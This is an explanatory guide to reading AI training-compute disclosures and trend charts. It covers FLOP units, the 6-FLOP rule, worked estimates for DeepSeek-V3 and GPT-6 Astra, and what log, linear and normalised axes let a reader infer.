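# How to interpret training-compute disclosures and trend charts in AI model releases

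## What is training compute, and how is a model trained?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an artificial intelligence model, and it is the usual measure of the size of a training effort. Companies that build the leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seldom publish a total. They publish charts, multiples of an earlier model's compute, chip counts, costs or upper limits, and forecasters and regulators try to estimate a trend from these. Following their reasoning takes some familiarity with the unit, the stages of training, and the kind of axis usually used to plot the results.

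### FLOP and FLOP/s

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the nonprofit research institute's public database of AI models, counts such a step as two FLOP, as chip makers do when they state speeds. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers.

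A FLOP is a unit of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The common abbreviation "FLOPs" is ambiguous because the final "s" can mark a plural or stand for "per second". The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* proposed dropping it for that reason, but usage still varies. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, writes "1,648 TFLOPs per GPU" for the speed its chips reached in a record training benchmark. This means 1,648 trillion operations per second on one chip, or about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP over a full day. (10^20 is a one followed by 20 zeros.) The size of the number usually shows which meaning is intended. A figure near 10^15 is probably a chip's speed, and a figure near 10^24 is almost certainly a training total.

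Some papers state compute as a rate multiplied by a time, as electricity bills state energy in kilowatt-hours. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

*How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook by Google DeepMind researchers, has a worked example that uses both quantity (FLOP) and rate (FLOP/s). Its chapter "Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs" puts the total for LLaMA 3-70B, an open model from Meta, at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One of Google's TPU v5p chips has a peak rate of 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a single chip running at its peak would need 435 years. A cluster of 8,960 chips, each achieving 40% of its peak, would need about 44 days. That percentage is the run's utilisation. Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50% for large runs, since chips spend much of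 their time waiting on memory and the network. Outsiders often have to estimate a run's total FLOP as chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation.

### From pretraining to release

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the parameters in stages, each starting from the result of the one before. Few developers describe all the stages in public. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes them for a family of six open models, and this section uses the largest as its example.

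Training begins with pretraining, which starts with parameters that encode nothing about language. The training software gives the model a passage of web text, code, mathematics or scientific writing, the model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The K2 team repeated this for 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining gave K2 most of its knowledge and used most of the compute.

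The team then trained the model with the same next-token objective on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, a stage developers call mid-training. During this stage, they increased the longest text the model could handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. Since the objective does not change, mid-training is easiest to think of as the last part of pretraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "base model" only for the model after mid-training. This fits the common meaning of the term, which is a model that has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

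Training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but it trains on demonstrations of what it should do, such as a well-answered question or a completed coding task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without a demonstration to copy, sometimes using a search engine or working inside an isolated computer. A checking program or another model scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. The model has to generate each rollout before learning from it, which takes compute that pretraining does not require.

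The textbook order is fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second. Liu and colleagues roughly follow it, with a stage in between that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Other developers depart from it quite freely:

- The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), trained a separate expert model for each subject area, every one of them by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate the experts, a form of distillation.
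- The K2 team did reinforcement learning first, on five separate copies of its largest model. It merged the copies by combining their parameters, and fine-tuned last. The fine-tuning took 8.6 days and the reinforcement learning 4.7, though the second figure counts only the longest chain of runs, because the copies trained side by side.
- DeepSeek's earlier R1 went round twice, from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and back through both, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recounts.

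A model's "reinforcement learning stage" may be one run, several in sequence or several in parallel, so anyone reporting a compute figure for that stage needs to specify which runs it covers.

Before release, developers test the finished model for safety and make it cheaper to run. They can also post-train one base model several times and release each result under its own name. Two models with different names may therefore share most of their training compute.

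### Active parameters and the 6-FLOP rule

The number of tokens processed during pretraining and the number of parameters used for each token give a good estimate of total pretraining compute.

In a dense model, the second number is the parameter count, because every token passes through every parameter. Most leading open models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Many of their layers consist of separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Liu and colleagues' model has 64 experts in a layer and sends each token to 6 of them, plus 2 that every token uses. It has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. The gap is far wider in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

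Each active parameter costs about 6 FLOP per token in training, and the 6 comes from two passes through the model.

In the forward pass the model computes its prediction. Nearly all of the work is multiplying incoming numbers by parameters and adding up the products, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass the training software works out how each parameter contributed to the error. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, puts this at about twice the forward cost, because every layer needs two calculations in place of one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which is what the software needs in order to adjust them. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs. The inputs are not adjustable, but they are the outputs of the layer before, and without this result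 the calculation could not continue backwards through the model. As another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, derives in full, each of the two is as large as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP, for 6 in total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

If a model with 1 billion active parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens of text, each token takes 2 billion FLOP in the forward pass and 4 billion in the backward pass. The total is 6 billion × 100 billion, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The LLaMA figure above comes from the same calculation, 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion.

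The rule uses only active parameters, and using the total instead can greatly change the estimate. Two of the K2 models trained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens. One is dense, with 32 billion parameters, and the rule gives it about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The other has 36 billion parameters but activates under 5 billion of them, so its estimate is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh as much. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which trained on 33 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using its total parameter count would make the estimate some 33 times too high.

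The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. By the textbook's estimate, this omitted compute exceeds all the rest in a large model only once a training text reaches about 64,000 tokens. Pretraining texts are much shorter (about 8,000 tokens for K2-Horizon), so the omission has little effect on the estimate there. It matters more in the last stages of mid-training, where texts are very long, though these stages use comparatively few tokens. Epoch AI still prefers counting operations to working from chips and time when it has the information for both, because counting doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

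### Orders of magnitude and log axes

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Epoch AI lists an image-recognition network from 2010 that took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to train, and the largest run in its summary of key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. The two differ by twelve orders of magnitude, so the smaller would be invisible on an ordinary axis long enough to show the larger. Charts of training compute therefore nearly always use a log axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios.

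Suppose a company releases one model a year for three years, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, and someone plots them on a chart 10 centimetres high.

| Year | Training compute | Height, ordinary axis from 0 to 10^24 | Height, log axis from 10^22 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^22 FLOP | 0.1 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 10^23 FLOP | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| 3 | 10^24 FLOP | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On the linear axis, the points stay near zero and then rise steeply. On the log axis, they lie on a straight line, which always means growth by a constant factor.

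On a log axis, a point halfway between the marks for 10^23 and 10^24 stands for about 3.2 × 10^23, not the 5.5 × 10^23 it would on a linear axis. A doubling covers only three-tenths of the distance between one power of ten and the next, so models that look close together may differ by a factor of two. A line can also flatten even if the yearly increases in compute aren't shrinking. If the fourth model in the example had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the line would rise less than half as steeply as before, but that model would still have used more compute than the first three combined.

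Growth rates for compute are also ratios. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, a tenfold rise takes about 17 months.

### Why outsiders want the figure

Much of the interest in training compute goes back to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. They trained many language models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of text held back from training. The loss fell along a single smooth curve as compute rose across eight orders of magnitude. Such a relationship is called a scaling law. This one is a power law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. It appears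 as a straight line on a chart with log scales on both axes.

The law applies only to runs that have enough data and use their compute efficiently. The same compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. A well-known 2022 study, usually called Chinchilla, fitted the relationship again and counted parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan's team left out the parameters that translate tokens into numbers, while the Chinchilla team counted all of them. Even researchers who publish everything have therefore used more than one definition of "compute".

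Loss also doesn't directly measure what users care about. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar formula to how often models solve benchmark problems, so scaling laws can describe test results too. They work best within one family of models. Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores are harder to predict from compute when data and training methods differ, although scores and compute remain correlated.

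If models improve with compute at a roughly known rate, a forecast of compute is also a partial forecast of ability. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how large a training run the world could support by the end of the decade. Its estimate based only on the available text, images and video ranged from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a spread of more than three orders of magnitude. Lawmakers also use training compute, because they can write a threshold into law before a model exists. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models from 10^25 FLOP upwards, as *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) explains.

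However, the inputs are often missing. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that authors only sometimes report how many operations their model needs, and that readers mostly have to infer it from the design. This is a short calculation for open models such as K2-Horizon. But the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 do not disclose the design or the training data, as Liu and colleagues point out, so nobody outside those companies can fill in the number of active parameters or tokens.

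## What do companies disclose, and can the figures be put in one unit?

A reader can convert most published compute figures to FLOP by supplying whatever the company left out, but the result is only as accurate as those inputs. The error is small for a few models, though plausible answers for others differ by a factor of five.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford University, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave thirteen companies an average of about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop is because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose most of what the index covers. Training compute was among the subjects the companies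 disclosed least about, along with training data and the use of models after release.

The table below sorts disclosures from the strongest to the weakest.

| Disclosure | Example | What a reader must supply to reach FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total in FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Nothing |
| Chip-hours | DeepSeek-V3; gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Peak speed of the chip, utilisation |
| Cost | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Price of a chip-hour, type of chip, peak speed, utilisation |
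| Chip count | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Duration, peak speed, utilisation |
| Multiple of an earlier model | Grok 4 (xAI) | The earlier model's total |
| Remark without a number | Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | No conversion is possible |

### From a stated total to a passing remark

Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is the standard example of full disclosure. Meta put the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It also published the inputs, and 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives the same total. Meta measured utilisation at 38 to 43%, and its model card lists 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. H100s running at their peak for that long would do 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the stated total is 35% of the peak. This is lower than the measured utilisation because GPU-hours keep accumulating while engineers deal with a failure and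 restart, whereas Meta measured utilisation while the run was going.

Makers of the leading models now rarely publish this much detail. Some give an upper limit in FLOP. Anthropic, for example, stated that a model used less than 10^26 FLOP. This is in the right unit, but the actual figure could be anywhere below the limit.

Chip-hours are the next most useful figure. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, gives 2.1 million H100-hours. At the usual utilisation of 30 to 50%, that is 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI also published the number of active parameters, 5.1 billion, but described the training text only as "trillions of tokens". By the 6-FLOP rule, that much compute would imply 73 to 122 trillion tokens, several times what DeepSeek reports for V3 or V4-Pro. The dataset may have been that large, but it seems more likely that utilisation was well below 30%,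 or that many of the hours went to generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, the estimates fall to 24 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader who assumes an ordinary pretraining run can therefore overestimate compute by a factor of three or more, even from a precise number of chip-hours.

Converting a cost into FLOP also requires a guess at the hourly price of the chips. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. If we assume that this means $20 million to $50 million, that Anthropic used H100s or something equivalent, that an hour on one cost $2 to $4, and that utilisation was again 30 to 50%, the total is anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The range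 is wide partly because Amodei gave only a rough cost, which was precise enough for his purpose of denying reports that the model had cost billions.

A chip count gives the size of the training cluster but not how long it ran. The most prominent recent example is OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. A full calculation for this case appears later in the section.

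Converting a multiple, such as those xAI gave for Grok 4, to FLOP requires the earlier model's total. Even if the ratio is exact, outsiders who know the earlier total only to within a factor of three know the new one no better. A multiple may also refer to something other than compute, such as the number of chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spoken of 400,000 GPUs for OpenAI's next model, about four times as many as for Astra. Four times the chips would do four times the work only if they were equally fast, equally busy and ran for as long. With the same kind of chip but a run half as long, the compute would only double.

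The last entry in the table is a remark with no number. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score on the company's internal capability index to more compute and to organisational investment. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model card names the hardware, Google's own TPU chips. The chip type would help a reader who also had the number of chips or hours. The remark alone indicates that compute went up but not by how much, and it doesn't separate the effect of the compute from that of the other investment.

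### DeepSeek-V3 calculated two ways

DeepSeek-V3 is a good model on which to test the conversions, because DeepSeek published both the inputs to the 6-FLOP rule and the chip-hours. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

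The other route starts from the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same speed at the arithmetic that matters here. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. In BF16, the 16-bit number format that most large runs have used, an H800 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If every chip had run at that speed for every second:

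2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing 3.3 by 9.5 gives a utilisation of about 35%.

DeepSeek's reported hours are consistent with each other. At the reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 2.664 million GPU-hours. That is 54 days on 2,048 chips, which matches DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. DeepSeek also reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model, so the hours shouldn't include much repeated work.

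Both calculations should cover the same stage of training. The 14.8 trillion tokens were used in pretraining alone, but DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours extending the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 on post-training, for 2.788 million in all. Dividing by that total would lower the utilisation figure to 33%. The error is small here but would be large for a model with heavy reinforcement learning.

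Most of the missing 65% went to moving data and waiting. DeepSeek-V3's experts are on different machines, so each token has to travel to the experts the router picks and back. DeepSeek puts the ratio of computation to communication at roughly 1:1 before optimisation. Its engineers wrote a schedule that runs the two at the same time, but sending and receiving data still occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processing units.

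The 6-FLOP rule also leaves out some of the chips' work, including attention. To save memory, DeepSeek discarded some intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculated them in the backward pass. It also trained a small extra module that predicts an additional token at each position; users can discard this module when running the model. The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 is therefore slightly low as a count of everything the hardware did, but it is the right figure to compare with other models' totals under the same rule.

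If DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours, an outsider assuming the chips ran at 30 to 50% of their peak BF16 speed would have estimated 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That range includes the correct figure, and its high end is 1.7 times its low end, which is about as precise as an estimate from chip-hours can be.

### Precision and the choice of peak

That outsider would also have been a little lucky, because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8 rather than BF16. FP8 numbers have half as many bits, and a chip can in theory multiply them twice as fast, so an H800 has an FP8 peak of nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Measured against that peak, the run's utilisation was 17%.

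A training run takes the same number of operations in FP8 as in BF16, but the chip's peak speed differs, so the utilisation percentage does too. A very efficient FP8 run could exceed 100% utilisation when measured against the BF16 peak. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, and DeepSeek's tests give some support for that. DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens in each format, and the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

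DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was between 17% and 35%, because DeepSeek kept attention, the router and several other sensitive parts in BF16 or a more precise format. If nine-tenths of the operations ran in FP8 and the rest in BF16, utilisation would be about 19% of the hardware's peak for that mixture.

Converting chip-hours to FLOP therefore requires a peak throughput and a utilisation rate for the same number format. The commonly assumed utilisation of 30 to 50% comes mostly from BF16 runs. Combining it with the FP8 peak would put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1.7 to 2.9 times too high.

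Chip makers' data sheets can introduce another factor-of-two discrepancy. NVIDIA's sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for BF16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8, with a note that these are speeds "with sparsity". Sparsity lets the chip skip half of its multiplications when two out of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Parameters in large training runs almost never follow this pattern, so the peak speed for those runs is half the printed figure. The BF16 speed with sparsity also equals the FP8 speed without it, so a figure of "1,979" is ambiguous unless the conditions are recorded with it.

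| Peak used for DeepSeek-V3 | FLOP/s per chip | Apparent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 35% |
| FP8, or BF16 with sparsity | 2.0 × 10^15 | 17% |
| FP8 with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | 9% |

All three rows describe the same 54 days of training. A low utilisation figure may mean that the run was inefficient, or only that the percentage was calculated against a high peak. If a company reports the percentage without the peak, readers can't tell which.

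### What the $5.6 million figure means

The best-known number about DeepSeek-V3 is its training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of the total and post-training for $10,000.

At $3.50 an hour instead of $2, DeepSeek's training would have cost $9.8 million instead of $5.576 million. The dollar figure therefore adds no information about compute beyond the hours, and readers can't reliably recover the hours from it without knowing the price. A reader who saw only the $5.576 million and guessed $3.50 an hour would calculate 1.6 million hours and underestimate the compute by 43%. DeepSeek avoided this problem by publishing the hours and the price with the cost, though much of the later discussion repeated only the cost.

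The figure also leaves out earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek states, and the price of buying the hardware. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in the training cluster would have cost about $41 million, seven times the rental figure. It is reasonable to count only the hours used for the model, since the chips were available for other work afterwards, but a company that wants to repeat the run first needs access to such a cluster.

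Costs are even harder to compare between companies. Amodei's "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is roughly four to nine times DeepSeek's figure. Amodei acknowledged that DeepSeek had built its model for a good deal less, though not by the ratios people were suggesting. DeepSeek gives a full breakdown at a stated hourly price, while Amodei gives a rounded sum without stating a price or listing what it covers, so some of the gap could come from differences in accounting.

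### GPT-6 Astra: a chip count and little else

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It described the model as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said at a briefing before the launch that the company used those GPUs for pretraining, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

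In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" and declined to discuss the model's internal details or architecture. He added that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but did not say what share, or whether he meant the same chips. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists results on about forty evaluations but gives no chip count, training time, number format or FLOP total.

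For this calculation, OpenAI thus supplies only a minimum number of chips, their location and the stage of training. The remaining inputs come from other sources.

The information about chip type comes from Huang, whose company sells the chips. He posted that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", a system that puts 72 GPUs in one rack. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) has the right number in its headline, but the article adds "server racks" after Huang's phrase. A hundred thousand such racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. At 140 kilowatts per rack, the figure the news site Infobae uses in its own estimate, they would draw 14 gigawatts before cooling. Infobae estimates only 1.2 gigawatts for 400,000 GPUs, including cooling. Calculating Astra's compute from PC Gamer's sentence would give a result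 72 times too high.

Huang's description fits what OpenAI had at the site. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, was trained at Abilene on NVIDIA's GB200 systems, which are Grace Blackwell machines. Astra may have used the newer GB300 version instead, but the difference hardly matters here because both have the same peak speeds. Without sparsity, each GPU peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16 and about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8.

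The duration is the weakest input. Infobae gives 90 to 120 days without naming a source. It also reports an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but this can't be used to check the compute, because the article calculates it from the same duration and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Using 100,000 GPUs would cost $540 million for 90 days at the lower price and $1.01 billion for 120 days at the higher price.

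OpenAI's one hint about dates came in March 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped a model then in training at Abilene would be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, a page on the site LifeArchitect that collects such statements, identifies the model as GPT-6, but this is the site's guess. If the guess is right, Astra was already in training nearly six months before its release. OpenAI also delayed the release for extra safety tests, so the launch date is a poor guide to when training ended.

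With 100,000 GPUs, 90 days, the BF16 peak and 35% utilisation (DeepSeek-V3's figure), the estimate is:

100,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The next table changes one input at a time, using plausible values rather than limits. For example, "more than 100,000" has no upper limit, so 120,000 is only an illustration.

| Input | Values tried | Estimate in FLOP | Highest ÷ lowest |
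|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 100,000 to 120,000 | 6.8 to 8.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 |
| Duration, as in Infobae | 90 to 120 days | 6.8 to 9.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 |
| Utilisation | 30 to 50% | 5.8 to 9.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 |
| Duration, allowing a shorter run | 60 to 120 days | 4.5 to 9.1 × 10^26 | 2 |
| Precision | BF16 or FP8 | 6.8 × 10^26 or 1.4 × 10^27 | 2 |

If Infobae's dates are right, precision is the unknown that widens the range most. Precision also affects utilisation, because a chip that calculates twice as fast is harder to keep supplied with data. An FP8 run at 50% of its peak would be remarkable given that DeepSeek managed 17%, so a fairer upper case is FP8 at 40%. A low case is BF16 at 30%. These cases give a range of 0.75 to 2 × 10^15 useful operations per second for each GPU. That is a factor of 2.7, which is more than the uncertainty in duration adds, even if the shorter run is included.

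A 60-day run in the low case gives 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and a 120-day run in the high case gives 2.1 × 10^27. This range covers pretraining only, and a run shorter than 60 days or longer than 120 would widen it. OpenAI could halve the range by publishing the run's start and end dates.

This range is enough to place Astra above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and very probably above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. Even in the low case, OpenAI's largest training run would have passed 10^26 FLOP after about 15 days. The range is too wide to rank Astra against Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most plausible values for Astra are higher, but a 60-day run in BF16 would fall below that estimate.

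## What does a chart with unlabelled or relative axes establish?

Companies often show compute in a chart without stating it in the text. A reader can recover every total on the chart if the axis has numbers and a unit, but may learn only which model used more compute if it has neither.

### What a reader can recover from each kind of axis

The table assumes that the company drew its chart to scale.

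| Axis | Total in FLOP | Ratio between two models on the chart | What else the reader can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and a unit | Yes | Yes | How the models compare with other companies' |
| Multiples of a reference model | Only with the reference's total | Yes | How large each increase was, in multiples of the reference |
| Log, with ticks but no numbers | No | Only if the tick step is known | Whether the growth factor rose or fell |
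| Linear from zero, no numbers | No | Yes, from the heights | Which increase was larger |
| Linear from an unknown start, no numbers | No | No | Which increase was larger |
| No marks, and no statement of the scale | No | No | The order of the models |

A normalised axis shows compute as multiples of a reference amount. If one model is at 0.02 and another at 0.1, the second took five times as much compute, whatever the reference was, because dividing one value by the other cancels it. Readers can't combine two companies' normalised charts, because 1 stands for a different amount on each. Anyone who learns the total compute for one model on a normalised chart can calculate the totals for all the others.

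On a linear axis that starts at C₀, a bar's height is proportional to C − C₀, where C is the model's compute. The ratio of two heights equals the ratio of compute only if C₀ is zero, which is why bar charts are supposed to start at zero. As Wilke explains in *The principle of proportional ink*, a bar that starts anywhere else shows two conflicting values, one by its length and one by its end point. A dot avoids this problem because it has no length. Across five studies in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) found that a cut-off axis made differences look larger to 83.5% of participants, and that the effect persisted even after participants were taught about it.

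A single labelled value may not show how much a quantity grew. Stephen Few (2012), who writes about data visualisation, reproduces a chart of "skyrocketing" sales with the axis values removed and only the last point labelled, at $19,560,001. Few comments that without a second value there is "absolutely no way to know the extent of the increase". Two labelled values are enough to reconstruct an axis if the reader knows whether it is linear or log; otherwise, the reader needs a third.

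On a log axis without numbers, the ratio between two points depends on the factor between neighbouring ticks. If that factor is k, two points d ticks apart differ by a factor of k^d. A gap of two and a half ticks is a factor of 316 if each tick is a tenfold step, but only 5.7 if each is a doubling. Small marks between the main ticks can reveal the step, because on a tenfold scale they get closer together towards the next power of ten. Readers can sometimes infer an axis's range correctly without numbers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord took the unnumbered axis of a chart for OpenAI's o1 to cover a factor of 100, and a later version with relative numbers confirmed it.

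Even a numbered log axis can mislead if the numbers are exponents. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, warns that a reader who misses the word "log" on such a chart will get a completely wrong idea of it, whereas labels written as powers of ten are hard to miss. On a compute chart, a reader who took the labels 25 and 26 at face value would think compute had grown by 4% when it had grown tenfold.

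Charts are also not always drawn to scale. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, its livestream showed a benchmark chart with a bar for 69.1% at the same height as one for 30.8%, and a bar for 52.8% taller than both, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out. Without the printed numbers, a viewer would have put the models in the wrong order. Sam Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, according to Futurism's *Off the Charts*. Viewers could check those bars against the printed scores, but they can't do this with an unlabelled compute bar.

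### One dataset, two trends

Suppose a company trains three models, A, B and C, and plots them on a chart 10 centimetres high.

| Model | Training compute | Height, linear axis from 0 to 10^26 | Height, log axis from 10^24 to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| B | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| C | 10 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 cm | 10 cm |

From A to B, the points rise 3 cm on both charts. From B to C, they rise 6 cm on the linear chart and 2 cm on the log chart, so growth seems to speed up on the first and slow down on the second. Both impressions are correct, because the increase in FLOP doubled from 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 while the growth factor fell from 4 to 2.5.

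If the company removes the numbers, a reader can't tell which version of the chart this is. Someone who measured the log version, thinking it was linear, would conclude that C took twice as much compute as A, when it took ten times as much. A linear axis can also exaggerate differences. If it starts at 0.8 × 10^25 instead of zero, B's bar is 16 times as tall as A's, although B took only four times the compute.

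A stated multiple can help identify the scale of an unlabelled axis. If the company writes "10x" between two bars and one is ten times as tall as the other, the axis is probably linear and starts at zero. If the taller bar is only twice the height, the axis either isn't linear or doesn't start at zero, or the chart isn't drawn to scale.

### GPT-4: a normalised axis that suits its claim

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots loss against training compute, with GPT-4's compute set to 1. The chart supports a claim about predictability. OpenAI wanted to know, before paying for the full run, how good the finished model would be, so it trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their losses:

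L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is compute, b is a negative number that sets how quickly loss falls, and c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

The normalised axis shows how far the fit was extrapolated, and so how demanding the test was. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published scaling laws, reads the chart as covering about ten orders of magnitude, from 10^−10 to 1, with the fitted models using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit therefore covers about six orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another four.

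Dividing every compute value by GPT-4's total does not weaken this result. If the total is T and a model trained with compute C sits at x = C/T on the axis, then aC^b becomes (aT^b)x^b. The constant in front changes, but the exponent b, the irreducible loss and the gap between prediction and outcome stay the same, so readers can judge the prediction without knowing T.

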